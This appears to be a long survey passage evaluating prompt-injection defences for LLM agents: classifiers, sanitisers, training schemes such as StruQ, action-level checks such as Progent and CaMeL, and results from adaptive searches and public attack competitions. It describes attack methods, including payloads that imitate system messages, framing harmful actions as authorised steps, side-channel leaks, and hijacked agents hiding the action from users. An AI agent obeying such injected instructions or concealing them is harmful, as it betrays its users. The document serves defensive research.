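| Spotlighting (prompt-level) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 13.9% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 45.6% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 47.4% |
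| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 2.3% | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| Action-level (four defences) | 0.0–8.2% | 0.0–7.7% | 26.3–63.2% | 0.8–2.8% | 0.5–4.6% | 38.6–78.9% |

AutoDojo has to return a new payload, which can score below the fixed one. When it does, the fixed payload's score is the better guide to the risk.

Adaptive search restored much of the success that attacks had lost to the three filters that stopped most fixed payloads, but little had been lost to the weaker defences. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and caution against treating small differences as findings. Success against PIGuard, however, rose from 0.0% to 28.0%, and those 109 additional successes are far too many to be due to chance.

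### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting puts markers around every tool result, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions between them. The reminder in the table is a simpler defence that puts a sentence before each tool result, telling the agent not to carry out any instructions the result contains.

Both methods rely on the model to act on the label. Sandwiching instead repeats the user's task to make it more prominent. This works against a payload that tells the agent to drop the task, but does little against one that presents the attacker's action as a step the task requires. Nasr and colleagues give a payload of the second kind as an example of how their search broke sandwiching. They saw no measurable difference between the attacks that succeeded with prompt-level defences and those that succeeded without them.

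Sandwiching, which repeats the prompt, looks useful against fixed payloads. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on a GPT-4.1 agent with four attacks and counted a case as broken if any worked. Sandwiching cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 54.5% to 29.9%, while delimiters cut it only to 51.5%.

The plain reminder worked surprisingly well on some models in Ma and colleagues' tests. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it held AutoDojo's ASR to 5.9%, lower than any of the four filters did, with no loss of utility. On GPT-5.4-mini, it cut the ASR from 8.7% to 2.1%. It helped much less on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because newer models follow it more reliably. Nasr and colleagues did not test this exact defence, and six rounds is a short search, so a more persistent attacker might do much better. Still, the reminder is worth including because it stops some attacks and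 adds almost nothing to the running cost.

### Classifiers

ProtectAI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, the software splits each tool result into sentences, scores each one and deletes those that look like attacks.

PromptGuard stopped few payloads of either kind. PIGuard and ProtectAI stopped many, but the agents completed far fewer user tasks. PIGuard's effect on GPT-4o-mini varied greatly between settings:

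| Setting | AutoDojo's ASR, no defence | AutoDojo's ASR, PIGuard | Utility, no defence | Utility, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 67.4% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Slack | 55.2% | 15.2% | 76.2% | 52.4% |
| Travel | 35.0% | 8.6% | 65.0% | 25.0% |

PIGuard generally blocked few attacks except where it also stopped the agent from doing much of its work, and there it blocked most of them. Part of the protection may therefore come from deleting a lot of text, harmful or not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on Gemini 2.5 Flash PIGuard cut AutoDojo's success in banking from 23.6% to 1.4% without reducing utility.

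Deleting single sentences may help an attacker. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed payload worked in 1 of 389 cases with no defence and in 11 with ProtectAI. One possible reason is that the classifier removed the sentences that would have led the model to refuse and left the instruction in place. The numbers are small, and Ma and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

Ma and colleagues think training classifiers on AutoDojo's payloads is worthwhile, even though the attacker can then rerun the search. They did not test how many rounds of retraining and renewed attack a classifier could withstand, or whether the search would take more resources each round. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several filters used together, though they give no figures for the combinations. They still recommend detectors as one layer of a defence, because these are easy to install and stop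 careless attackers.

### Model-based sanitisers

A general language model can judge whether a sentence makes sense in its context, unlike a small classifier that scores one sentence at a time. PromptArmor uses an unmodified commercial model to check each tool result for injections. If the model finds one, it copies out the injected text. The software then searches for that text in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. The agent continues with what is left.

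With GPT-4.1 as both agent and sanitiser, none of the four fixed attacks succeeded in any of AgentDojo's 629 cases. The sanitiser missed 0.13% of contaminated results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. As an undefended agent, the same model was hijacked in more than half the cases. Models seem to spot injections much more easily when that is their only job.

The sanitiser has to be a fairly capable model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections at first, and 16% after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 76% of injections when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors in either mode.

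Shi and colleagues also ran an adaptive test using AgentVigil, the template search based on software fuzzing. They ran it once against the undefended agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor, took the five best templates from each run, and tried both sets on both agents.

| Templates developed against | ASR, no defence | ASR, PromptArmor | Injections PromptArmor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
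| The undefended agent | 70.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| The agent with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

PromptArmor passed, but the last column gives reason to doubt the test. A search that adapts to a filter should produce payloads that the filter misses more often. Here PromptArmor missed fewer of the adapted payloads than of the templates developed without it, and the adapted payloads also worked about half as well on the undefended agent. AgentVigil uses successful attempts to guide its search, and it seems to have found almost none. The result could therefore reflect a very strong filter or a weak search. Several of PromptArmor's developers also created AgentVigil, so the test was not independent.

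Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested PromptArmor. Wang, Zhang and Gu independently compared detectors and found far higher error rates for it than Shi and colleagues report with GPT-4.1, but they did not use an attacker who adapted to PromptArmor.

Of the defences in Ma and colleagues' study, DataFilter is the most similar to PromptArmor. It is a language model fine-tuned to read the user's request together with a tool result and return the result with any injection removed. It hardly affected utility. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it cut the fixed payload's success from 22.6% to 2.3%, but AutoDojo still reached 14.7%, close to the 16.5% it achieved with no defence. PromptArmor might withstand adaptive attacks better, because it relies on a larger model's general knowledge, while DataFilter was trained on examples of attacks. A search as persistent as Nasr and colleagues' would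 test this fairly.

### Training a model to separate instructions from data

The defences above leave the agent's model unchanged. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) changes the model to separate instructions from data, as programmers do with databases. A program places the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions only from the first section.

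The training set starts as an ordinary collection of instructions and good answers. Half the examples stay as they are. In up to a quarter, the software adds an unrelated instruction to the end of the data. In up to another quarter, it adds a fake answer and fake section markers, to make the original task look finished, and then an unrelated instruction. The correct answer always responds only to the original instruction.

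Chen and colleagues applied StruQ to two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, and tested it with attacks that tried to make the model print a particular word. Handwritten attacks, some of which had succeeded 96% of the time, now succeeded at most 2% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Automated attacks succeeded more often. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral, while GCG still succeeded in more than half of cases on both. Chen and colleagues said that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

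StruQ's own adaptive test used nine kinds of slightly altered section markers that the program would not delete, and none worked more than 1% of the time. That test concentrated on the markers, which StruQ protects well. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker could write any text, and it succeeded in every case they tried, usually by imitating a message from the system. This is what one would expect from Ye and colleagues' findings on role confusion.

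Chen and colleagues also partly attribute the weakness to training, where the injected instructions were unrelated to the user's instruction. The model learned to ignore unrelated tasks but saw few related ones, and about two thirds of the successful TAP payloads they examined were closely related in meaning to the user's instruction.

SecAlign, a successor, trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the legitimate instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction. Shi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it followed instructions poorly in AgentDojo even without an attack. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, does not have this problem. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, it completed 73% of user tasks, compared with 57% for the original Llama. The fixed payload worked on it in 5% of scenarios and the search in 96%. The search needed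 a median of 37 queries, up from 14 on the original, so the training slowed the search but rarely stopped it. Wang and colleagues, using their METAPI toolkit, also retested Meta-SecAlign and MELON, along with two action-level defences, on more realistic tasks. None of the four consistently combined strong security with strong utility.

OpenAI used a related scheme, called the instruction hierarchy, to train GPT-4o-mini to rank messages by their source. The fixed payload still worked on the model in more than half of Ma and colleagues' cases, but they had no version without this training to compare it with.

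Nasr and colleagues do not rule out training as a defence. Training gave image classifiers real protection when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, instead of using a fixed set. OpenAI's GPT-Red follows that approach. GPT-5.6 did much better against attacks withheld from its training than Meta-SecAlign did against the search, but the tests were very different and outsiders have not repeated OpenAI's.

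### A checklist for success rates under a defence

Nasr and colleagues report an ASR of 71% against PIGuard, while Ma and colleagues report 28.0%. Both figures can be right. The answers to six questions explain the gap, and the same questions apply to any ASR measured under a defence.

1. Who attacked, and could they adapt? Both teams used a strong language model to revise payloads. It also matters whether the testers have a stake in the outcome. Two of AutoDojo's developers, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, had helped to create PIGuard, which makes their report of its failure more convincing. They also helped to create ROPE, an action-level defence that did well in the same study, and there an outside retest would carry more weight.

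2. How large was the budget? Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries for one scenario. AutoDojo wrote six new payloads per goal. An ASR without a query count says little about a defence whose main effect is to slow the attacker down.

3. What feedback did the attacker get? The first team's search saw the agent's output and PIGuard's confidence score. AutoDojo saw only a count of successes, although extra feedback did not help it when Ma and colleagues supplied some.

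4. Which model and tasks were under attack? The 71% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo managed only 4.6% against the same filter. The tasks differed as well. Nasr and colleagues left out banking, which is where AutoDojo did best against PIGuard. In the two settings that both teams used, Slack and travel, AutoDojo's rate on GPT-4o-mini falls to about 11%. Results also age quickly. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers do not release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, so others cannot rerun the same attack when a new model appears. Ma and colleagues have released AutoDojo's code.

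5. What counts as one success? For Nasr and colleagues, a scenario is broken if any one of the 800 queries works. Ma and colleagues test one payload across several user tasks and count each task separately, which is much harder for the attacker. Researchers also disagree about what an injection is. Wang and colleagues argue that a company which changes the amount on its own bill is not injecting anything, because the amount is its to decide, whereas the same change made through a stranger's email would count. A study that includes the first kind of case will report a higher ASR against filters, which have no way to recognise it.

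6. What happened to utility? PIGuard reduced it from 74% to 39% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 67% to 44% on GPT-4o-mini. A filter can do worse than that. In AgentDyn's everyday errands, GPT-4o-mini with ProtectAI's classifier completed none of the 20 user tasks, yet it still carried out 47% of AutoDojo's attacks.

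## Defences that check or restrict the agent's actions

Filters, prompt-level defences and training all depend on a model handling hostile text correctly. Action-level defences assume that the model will sometimes obey a payload, so they put a check between the model and its tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating prompt injection as an authorisation problem. The check is whether the agent may make a particular tool call during a particular task, and rewording the payload should not change the result.

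The idea comes from older computer security. In 1972, J. P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a protected resource. It must be impossible to bypass or alter, and small enough for people to verify. A related principle, least privilege, gives a program only the permissions its job requires. An attacker who faces such a monitor gains little from fooling a text detector, because the attack can do harm only through calls that the rules allow or through a mistake in the rules.

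One request illustrates the main designs. A student asks the tutoring assistant to book a chemistry lesson with a named tutor at the tutor's first free hour. The assistant has to read the tutor's profile to find that hour, and an attacker has added a payload there, an instruction to log a false heart rate.

### Progent: permissions derived from the request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restrict the agent with rules about which tools it may call and with which arguments. In the example, their system would work as follows:

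1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the student's request into rules. The agent may read this tutor's profile and may book this tutor at any hour. The software blocks every call that matches no rule.
2. The agent reads the profile. The rule-writing model reads it too and proposes an update, which limits the booking rule to Tuesday at 4 pm, the first free hour.
3. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow. If they did, the software applies the update automatically. An update that allows anything new needs approval.
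4. The payload persuades the agent to call the health tracker. No rule allows this, so the software blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to book the lesson.

The payload might also cause the rule-writing model to propose a rule for the health tracker. The solver would identify the update as an expansion and hold it for approval. Shi, He and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink unless somebody approves an expansion. The operator can send expansions to a person, refuse them all or approve them all, though the last setting removes most of the protection. In the researchers' AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

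### CaMeL and FIDES: separating control from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by a team including two of AgentDojo's developers, introduced CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before any untrusted text arrives. According to Ma and colleagues, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools.

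For the student, the program would read the profile, have the quarantined model extract the first free hour, and pass that hour to the booking tool. The payload may fool the quarantined model, but the program contains no step that calls the health tracker. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks this record against a policy before every tool call. For example, the policy might allow a booking to use an hour from the profile but block sending private files to an email address from the profile.

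FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary agent loop but labels each piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything the model produces inherits the labels of everything in the model's context. If the assistant reads the profile directly, its context becomes untrusted, and a policy can then bar it from taking consequential actions.

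That rule alone would also block the booking, so FIDES stores the profile in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A quarantined model extracts the hour in a fixed format, so a sentence about heart rates cannot get through. The planning model can pass the variable to the booking tool without reading the profile.

Confidentiality labels combine by a simple rule. If a label is the set of people who may read something, the label for a context containing items A and B is

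readers(A and B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Suppose a student and a tutor are both allowed to read a lesson plan, but only the student is allowed to read a health record. Once both documents are in the model's context, only the student is allowed to read what the model writes, so the software can block a message to the tutor.

### AttriGuard: testing what caused the call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks tool calls after the agent proposes them, rather than fixing permissions in advance. It tests whether the agent would still propose a call if instructions in the untrusted text had less influence.

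1. The agent, having read the profile, proposes to log a heart rate.
2. Another model rewrites the profile. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences, changes commands into reports of what the text says, and, at the strictest setting, weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The agent runs again from the same point, with the same earlier tool calls but with the rewritten profile.
4. If the second run does not call the health tracker, the software blocks the original call. If it calls the same tool with different arguments, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.

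The quantity behind this test is the control effect of the untrusted text on a call c:

control effect = ln p(c) − ln p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability when the text can inform the agent but not steer it. In a made-up example, the profile raises the probability of the heart-rate call from 1% to 60%, a control effect of about 4.1, but raises the probability of the booking only from 90% to 95%, an effect of about 0.05. AttriGuard cannot get these probabilities from commercial models, so it uses the second run as a rough substitute.

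The agent acts on the original text and uses the rewritten version only for the check, because rewriting loses detail. When He and colleagues made a GPT-4.1-mini agent work from rewritten text alone, it completed 62% of user tasks, compared with 71% under the normal design.

### APEX: a contract and planted tokens

*APEX* (October 2026) is the most recent of these designs. Like CaMeL, it works out what the request authorises before the agent reads untrusted text. It then produces a contract that specifies each permitted action and how to determine its arguments. In the example, the booking hour has to be the earliest free one in the profile. When the agent proposes a booking, the software reconstructs the permitted hour from its record of the profile and refuses any other.

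APEX also plants traps, such as replacing an email address the task does not need with a random token. If the token later appears in a tool call, the agent has used information the request gave it no reason to use, so the software stops the call.

### Guarantees and assumptions

| Defence | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The agent makes no call outside its rules, and the rules never widen without approval | The first rules fit the request, and the approver refuses hostile expansions |
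| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add steps to the program, and each value reaches a tool only if the policy accepts its origin | The request is trustworthy, and the policies suit the setting |
| FIDES | The agent takes no action that the policy bars for data with the labels in question | The labels and policies are right, and the user's messages, system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy |
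| AttriGuard | None; the developers say it is not provably robust | Protection depends on the rewriting removing the payload's influence and on the judge being right |
| APEX | The agent takes no action, and uses no argument, that the contract does not authorise | The contract matches the request, the records of tool results are accurate, and the model chooses correctly where the contract leaves several values open |

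All five also require every harmful action to go through a tool call or other output that the software checks.

The conditions exclude some realistic attackers. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so its guarantee does not cover an MCP provider who changes a description after the user has approved the tool. It does cover a provider who changes only the returned values, since FIDES can label those untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that users sometimes paste hostile text into their own requests, and that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

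CaMeL can also leak information indirectly, through side channels. Its developers demonstrated two, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers. For example, if a program stops with an error whenever a private record contains a certain word, an attacker who sees whether the next web request arrives learns whether the word is there, even though no tool call sent the record. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the problem to CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, whose error handling makes it hard to prove where information can flow.

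### Tests with fixed payloads

In the developers' own tests with fixed payloads, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Attacks succeeded against FIDES when Costa and colleagues switched off its policy checks, so the protection comes from the policies and not from hiding text in variables.

The filters and trained defences that later failed also had early results like these, and few people have tested action-level defences against adaptive attacks.

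| Defence and agent's model | Who ran the test | Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o-mini | Outside researchers | Search with six new payloads per goal | 7.7% |
| Progent, GPT-4o | Its developers | Attacks on the rule-writing model, with every expansion approved | About 0.5% to 4.2% |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | A security company | One handwritten template | 2.6% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its developers | Search with up to 200 queries per case | 6.56% |
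| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | Its developers | Search with up to 200 queries per case | 9.84% |
| APEX, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Its developers | AutoDojo's search and two other methods, each on a different benchmark | 0% |

### Progent under adaptive attack

The 7.7% comes from Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo study. Of the five defences that held the fixed payload to a low ASR on GPT-4o-mini, Progent was the only one against which the search did not raise the ASR. However, the attacker was fairly weak, because its search was short and ran against a copy of Progent in which gpt-oss-120b wrote the rules, while the final test used GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by searching against the real configuration.

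Ma and colleagues also conclude that AutoDojo generally does better against defences that rely on a learned component at run time. One example is DRIFT, another action-level defence, which uses a model during the task to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request. The search raised ASR against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on action-level checks, retested Progent in June 2026. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker goal and ran each pairing three times. The small model Qwen2.5-7B served as both the agent and the rule writer. Their adaptive payload presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

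| Setting | ASR, no defence, standard payload | ASR, Progent, standard payload | ASR, Progent, adaptive payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workplace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% does not show that Progent withstands adaptive attackers. The researchers wrote one template by hand and did not run a search to improve it. They also never tested it on the undefended agent, so it may be a poor payload. They suspect this too, because softening the wording for the rule writer probably made the agent less likely to obey.

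The samples are also small. Slack has only 40 cases (eight tasks times five goals), so the fall there is two or three cases per run, and banking rose by about one case. The workplace results cannot be used to compare defences, because the agent ignored every payload even with no defence in place.

### AttriGuard and APEX under adaptive attack

AttriGuard faced a much stronger attacker, but its own developers, He and colleagues, ran the test. They adapted the search that Nasr and colleagues had used to break earlier defences. They gave the attacker model a description of AttriGuard and told it which calls the software had blocked. The attack succeeded in four of 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in six with Llama 3.3 70B. The Gemini result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 16%.

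Raising the limit from 200 to 500 queries did not produce any more successes on Gemini. The same search with 200 queries succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON, which also compares two runs of the agent. Against PromptArmor, which had performed almost perfectly in its developers' own adaptive test, the search succeeded in 30% of cases on Gemini and 41% on Llama.

Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker model could drop every command and just mention that the site had more information. An agent researching something for its user might visit the site without being told to, so the agent made the call again in the second run. AttriGuard's ASR therefore depends heavily on how many of the attacker's goals resemble something the user might want. Before testing, He and colleagues removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 cases because the attack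 needed no tool call or the user had let untrusted content decide what to do.

*APEX* reports no successes under three adaptive attacks, each on selected cases from a different benchmark. The published percentages imply that one set had only about 44 cases, so the true success rate there could still be as high as about 7%. The zeros also raise the same doubt as PromptArmor's own test, because AutoDojo's search has little to learn from if no payload succeeds.

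In the AutoDojo test, CaMeL's ASR rose from 10.75% to 26.25%. This is surprising because CaMeL had allowed no successful attacks in He and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo. The benchmark was different, and CaMeL needs policies for each setting, so the result may reflect how APEX's developers configured CaMeL. Nobody has published an independent test of APEX or AttriGuard with a search as persistent as Nasr and colleagues'.

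### Lost utility and computing cost

He et al. measured several defences on the same AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The time and token figures come from runs under attack, and the token counts exclude tokens used by any helper models.

| Defence | Utility without an attack | Time per task | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 11 seconds | 11,924 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 32 seconds | 12,804 |
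| CaMeL | 38.0% | 165 seconds | 126,572 |

The rise in utility is surprising because AttriGuard blocks calls. It also adds an instruction about how to group tool calls, which may have helped. But on Llama 3.3 70B, utility fell from 59.8% to 54.4%.

How much utility CaMeL loses seems to depend on the model that writes the program. CaMeL's developers report that with OpenAI's o3 it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its utility fell by 12 percentage points on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *APEX* and by 20 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under attack, however, CaMeL on Gemini completed about as many user tasks as the undefended agent (42.5% against 42.7%), because payloads diverted the undefended agent from its work.

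Progent's effect on utility depends more on the tasks. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, it reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points. On AgentDyn, where requests are more open-ended, utility fell from 46.7% to below 7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to below 7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. AgentDyn reports that CaMeL completed no user tasks on its benchmark and allowed no attacks, the same result as an agent that did nothing.

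In the June retest, Progent cut utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the rules and revisited them after each tool call. A larger model might write better rules, but Progent would still need the extra calls.

### False values inside permitted calls

An attacker may need only a call the agent has permission to make, such as paying a tutor's invoice on which the attacker has changed the account number. A student's request to pay the invoice doesn't contain the account number, so Progent's first rule has to allow any number. The rule writer may then narrow the rule to the number on the invoice, which is the attacker's. The software would apply that change automatically, because it removes permissions.

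A better defence is to track where values came from. CaMeL and FIDES can detect that the account number came from an untrusted document and refuse the payment or ask the student to approve it. But people who receive many approval requests tend to grant them without looking. The threat model in *APEX* excludes harm that the request itself permits, and the paper suggests adding a safety policy for the particular task. For payments, that could be a list of approved payees.

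### Misleading text shown to the user

The payload could instead make the assistant tell the student that the tutor has cancelled the lesson, or show a link to a phishing site. Neither involves a harmful tool call, so most of these defences have nothing to block. CaMeL's and AttriGuard's developers explicitly exclude such attacks, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists them among Progent's main limitations. APEX checks the final reply for its planted tokens, which may catch some copied content, but a false statement without a token would still reach the student.

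### Tasks that leave the action to the content

Requests to do everything on a to-do list remain a problem for these defences. AttriGuard's developers exclude cases where the user has fully delegated the decision, on the grounds that the agent is then doing what the user authorised. An APEX contract cannot fully express such a request in advance, so its developers propose that users limit who may supply instructions and which actions those people may authorise.

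Progent handles these tasks by requiring approval for new permissions. In its developers' main example, the user asks an agent to follow a to-do list in an email, and the agent needs new permissions after reading it. The approver has to allow the tools the list requires and refuse the one a payload requests later. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for action-level defences, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an operator can secure.

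### Policies written by a model

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its own rules. The approval step addresses this risk only if the approver is more careful than the model. The June retest let the rule writer add permissions as well as remove them, so it did not test the strictest form of Progent's guarantee.

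APEX avoids this attack by fixing the contract before any untrusted text arrives, but this leaves less flexibility later. Neither approach corrects a model that misreads the original request. If the first rules allow the assistant to use every health tool because the student once mentioned a medical appointment, the software will allow the call with the false heart rate.

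## Public competitions with human attackers

Language models wrote most of the payloads in the tests described so far, and each search reflected one research team's ideas. A public competition brings in hundreds of people with different ideas, pays them for success and records every attempt, including failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early example on Gray Swan Arena, a platform where people attack AI models for prize money. According to Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, participants caused about one policy violation for every 25 chats and successfully attacked every agent. Two other competitions focused on indirect injection.

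### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that Microsoft and its partners ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user whose assistant read the inbox, and tried to make the assistant send a message with specified content to a specified address.

For an attack to succeed, the assistant's search system had to retrieve the attacker's email, the defence had to miss it, and the assistant had to call its email tool with the right address and content. On the first two of four levels, the assistant always received the attacker's email. On the other two, the email had to rank among the ten most relevant to the user's question. The last level also required the assistant to copy a profit figure from another email.

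Participants knew which defence they faced and how it worked, but not the system prompt or the tool's exact name. The website showed them which stages each attempt had passed, but not the assistant's reply. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

The first phase had 621 participants and 370,724 submissions. The second added 218 participants and 90,916 submissions, bringing the totals to 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. The submissions include only 208,095 different texts because participants often tried the same email against several defences.

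In the first phase, the search system retrieved about 362,000 of the emails. The table shows what happened to them.

| Stage reached | Defence missed the email | Defence flagged the email |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant received the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also right | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only 3,000 emails counted as successes, less than 1% of submissions. Detection stopped another 21,400 that would otherwise have worked, or 88% of the potential successes.

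The assistant called the tool for 19% of the emails that the defences flagged but only 4% of those they missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off: wording that evades a detector tends to be worse at directing the agent. The gap probably overstates the trade-off, for two reasons. Spotlighting marks untrusted text but flags nothing, so every email sent against it alone counts as missed, and one of the two models almost never followed an email's instructions under spotlighting when the inbox was long. Some participants also sent harmless emails to study the defences.

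### How the email defences compared

The agents ran on Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, and GPT-4o-mini. Both models are now old, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the success rates.

Besides spotlighting, participants faced three detectors. Prompt Shield is Microsoft's text classifier. TaskTracker detects a change of task by comparing a model's internal activity before and after it processes the email. The third detector was a language model acting as a judge. Some levels combined all the defences.

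A raw ASR would depend on where teams chose to practise, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured what share of the teams that tried eventually succeeded. The second column below gives this share for GPT-4o-mini on the last level. The third column covers only teams that succeeded, across all levels. The last two columns come from tests after the competition, on the first phase's attacks and on 1,000 real office emails.

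| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | — | — | — |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| Judge model | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| Combined defences | 16.6% | — | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The judge detected 99.4% of attacks, yet almost a third of the teams got past it. Both figures can be true because the 99.4% covers attacks written against every defence, and most of those attacks were not meant to fool the judge. A team that faced the judge could keep revising until it found one of the rare emails that worked. The number of submissions varied widely, with a mean of 506 and a standard deviation of 948.

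For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with every defence in place, but the organisers changed too many things at once to show which change helped. A combined defence may also be hard to use, since the first version flagged one in ten ordinary office emails.

### Gray Swan's competition on hidden attacks

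*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition with a wider range of agents and newer models. Gray Swan ran the three-week competition with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 (3.2%). The prizes totalled $40,000, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026).

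Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved general tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The action was the same kind of work as the user's task. For example, participants might have to make an agent that was sorting email mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read.

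An attack usually also had to stay hidden from the user. Software checked whether the agent had performed the action, and a judge model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as not revealing the injection. Seven scenarios used only the software check and did not require concealment.

This requirement lowered the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in about 53% of those cases, for an ASR of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.5%, but its reply met the criteria in only 24% of the cases where it performed the action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures matter too, because the action causes harm even when the agent reports it.

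Those two models had the highest and lowest ASRs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) and Kimi K2 (4.8%) fell between them. General ability did not predict resistance well. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a graduate-level science test, but Gemini's ASR was much higher.

### Why every model eventually broke

A model counts as broken if a single attack succeeds in any scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore broken even though only about 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts (0.5%) succeeded. In the main rounds, attacks on it succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

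The rate per attempt is also low because it includes unfinished drafts. Participants could see the agent's response before submitting an attempt for a verdict, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. The 0.5% is therefore the success rate of an average attempt, not a person's chance of eventually succeeding. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the same model failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

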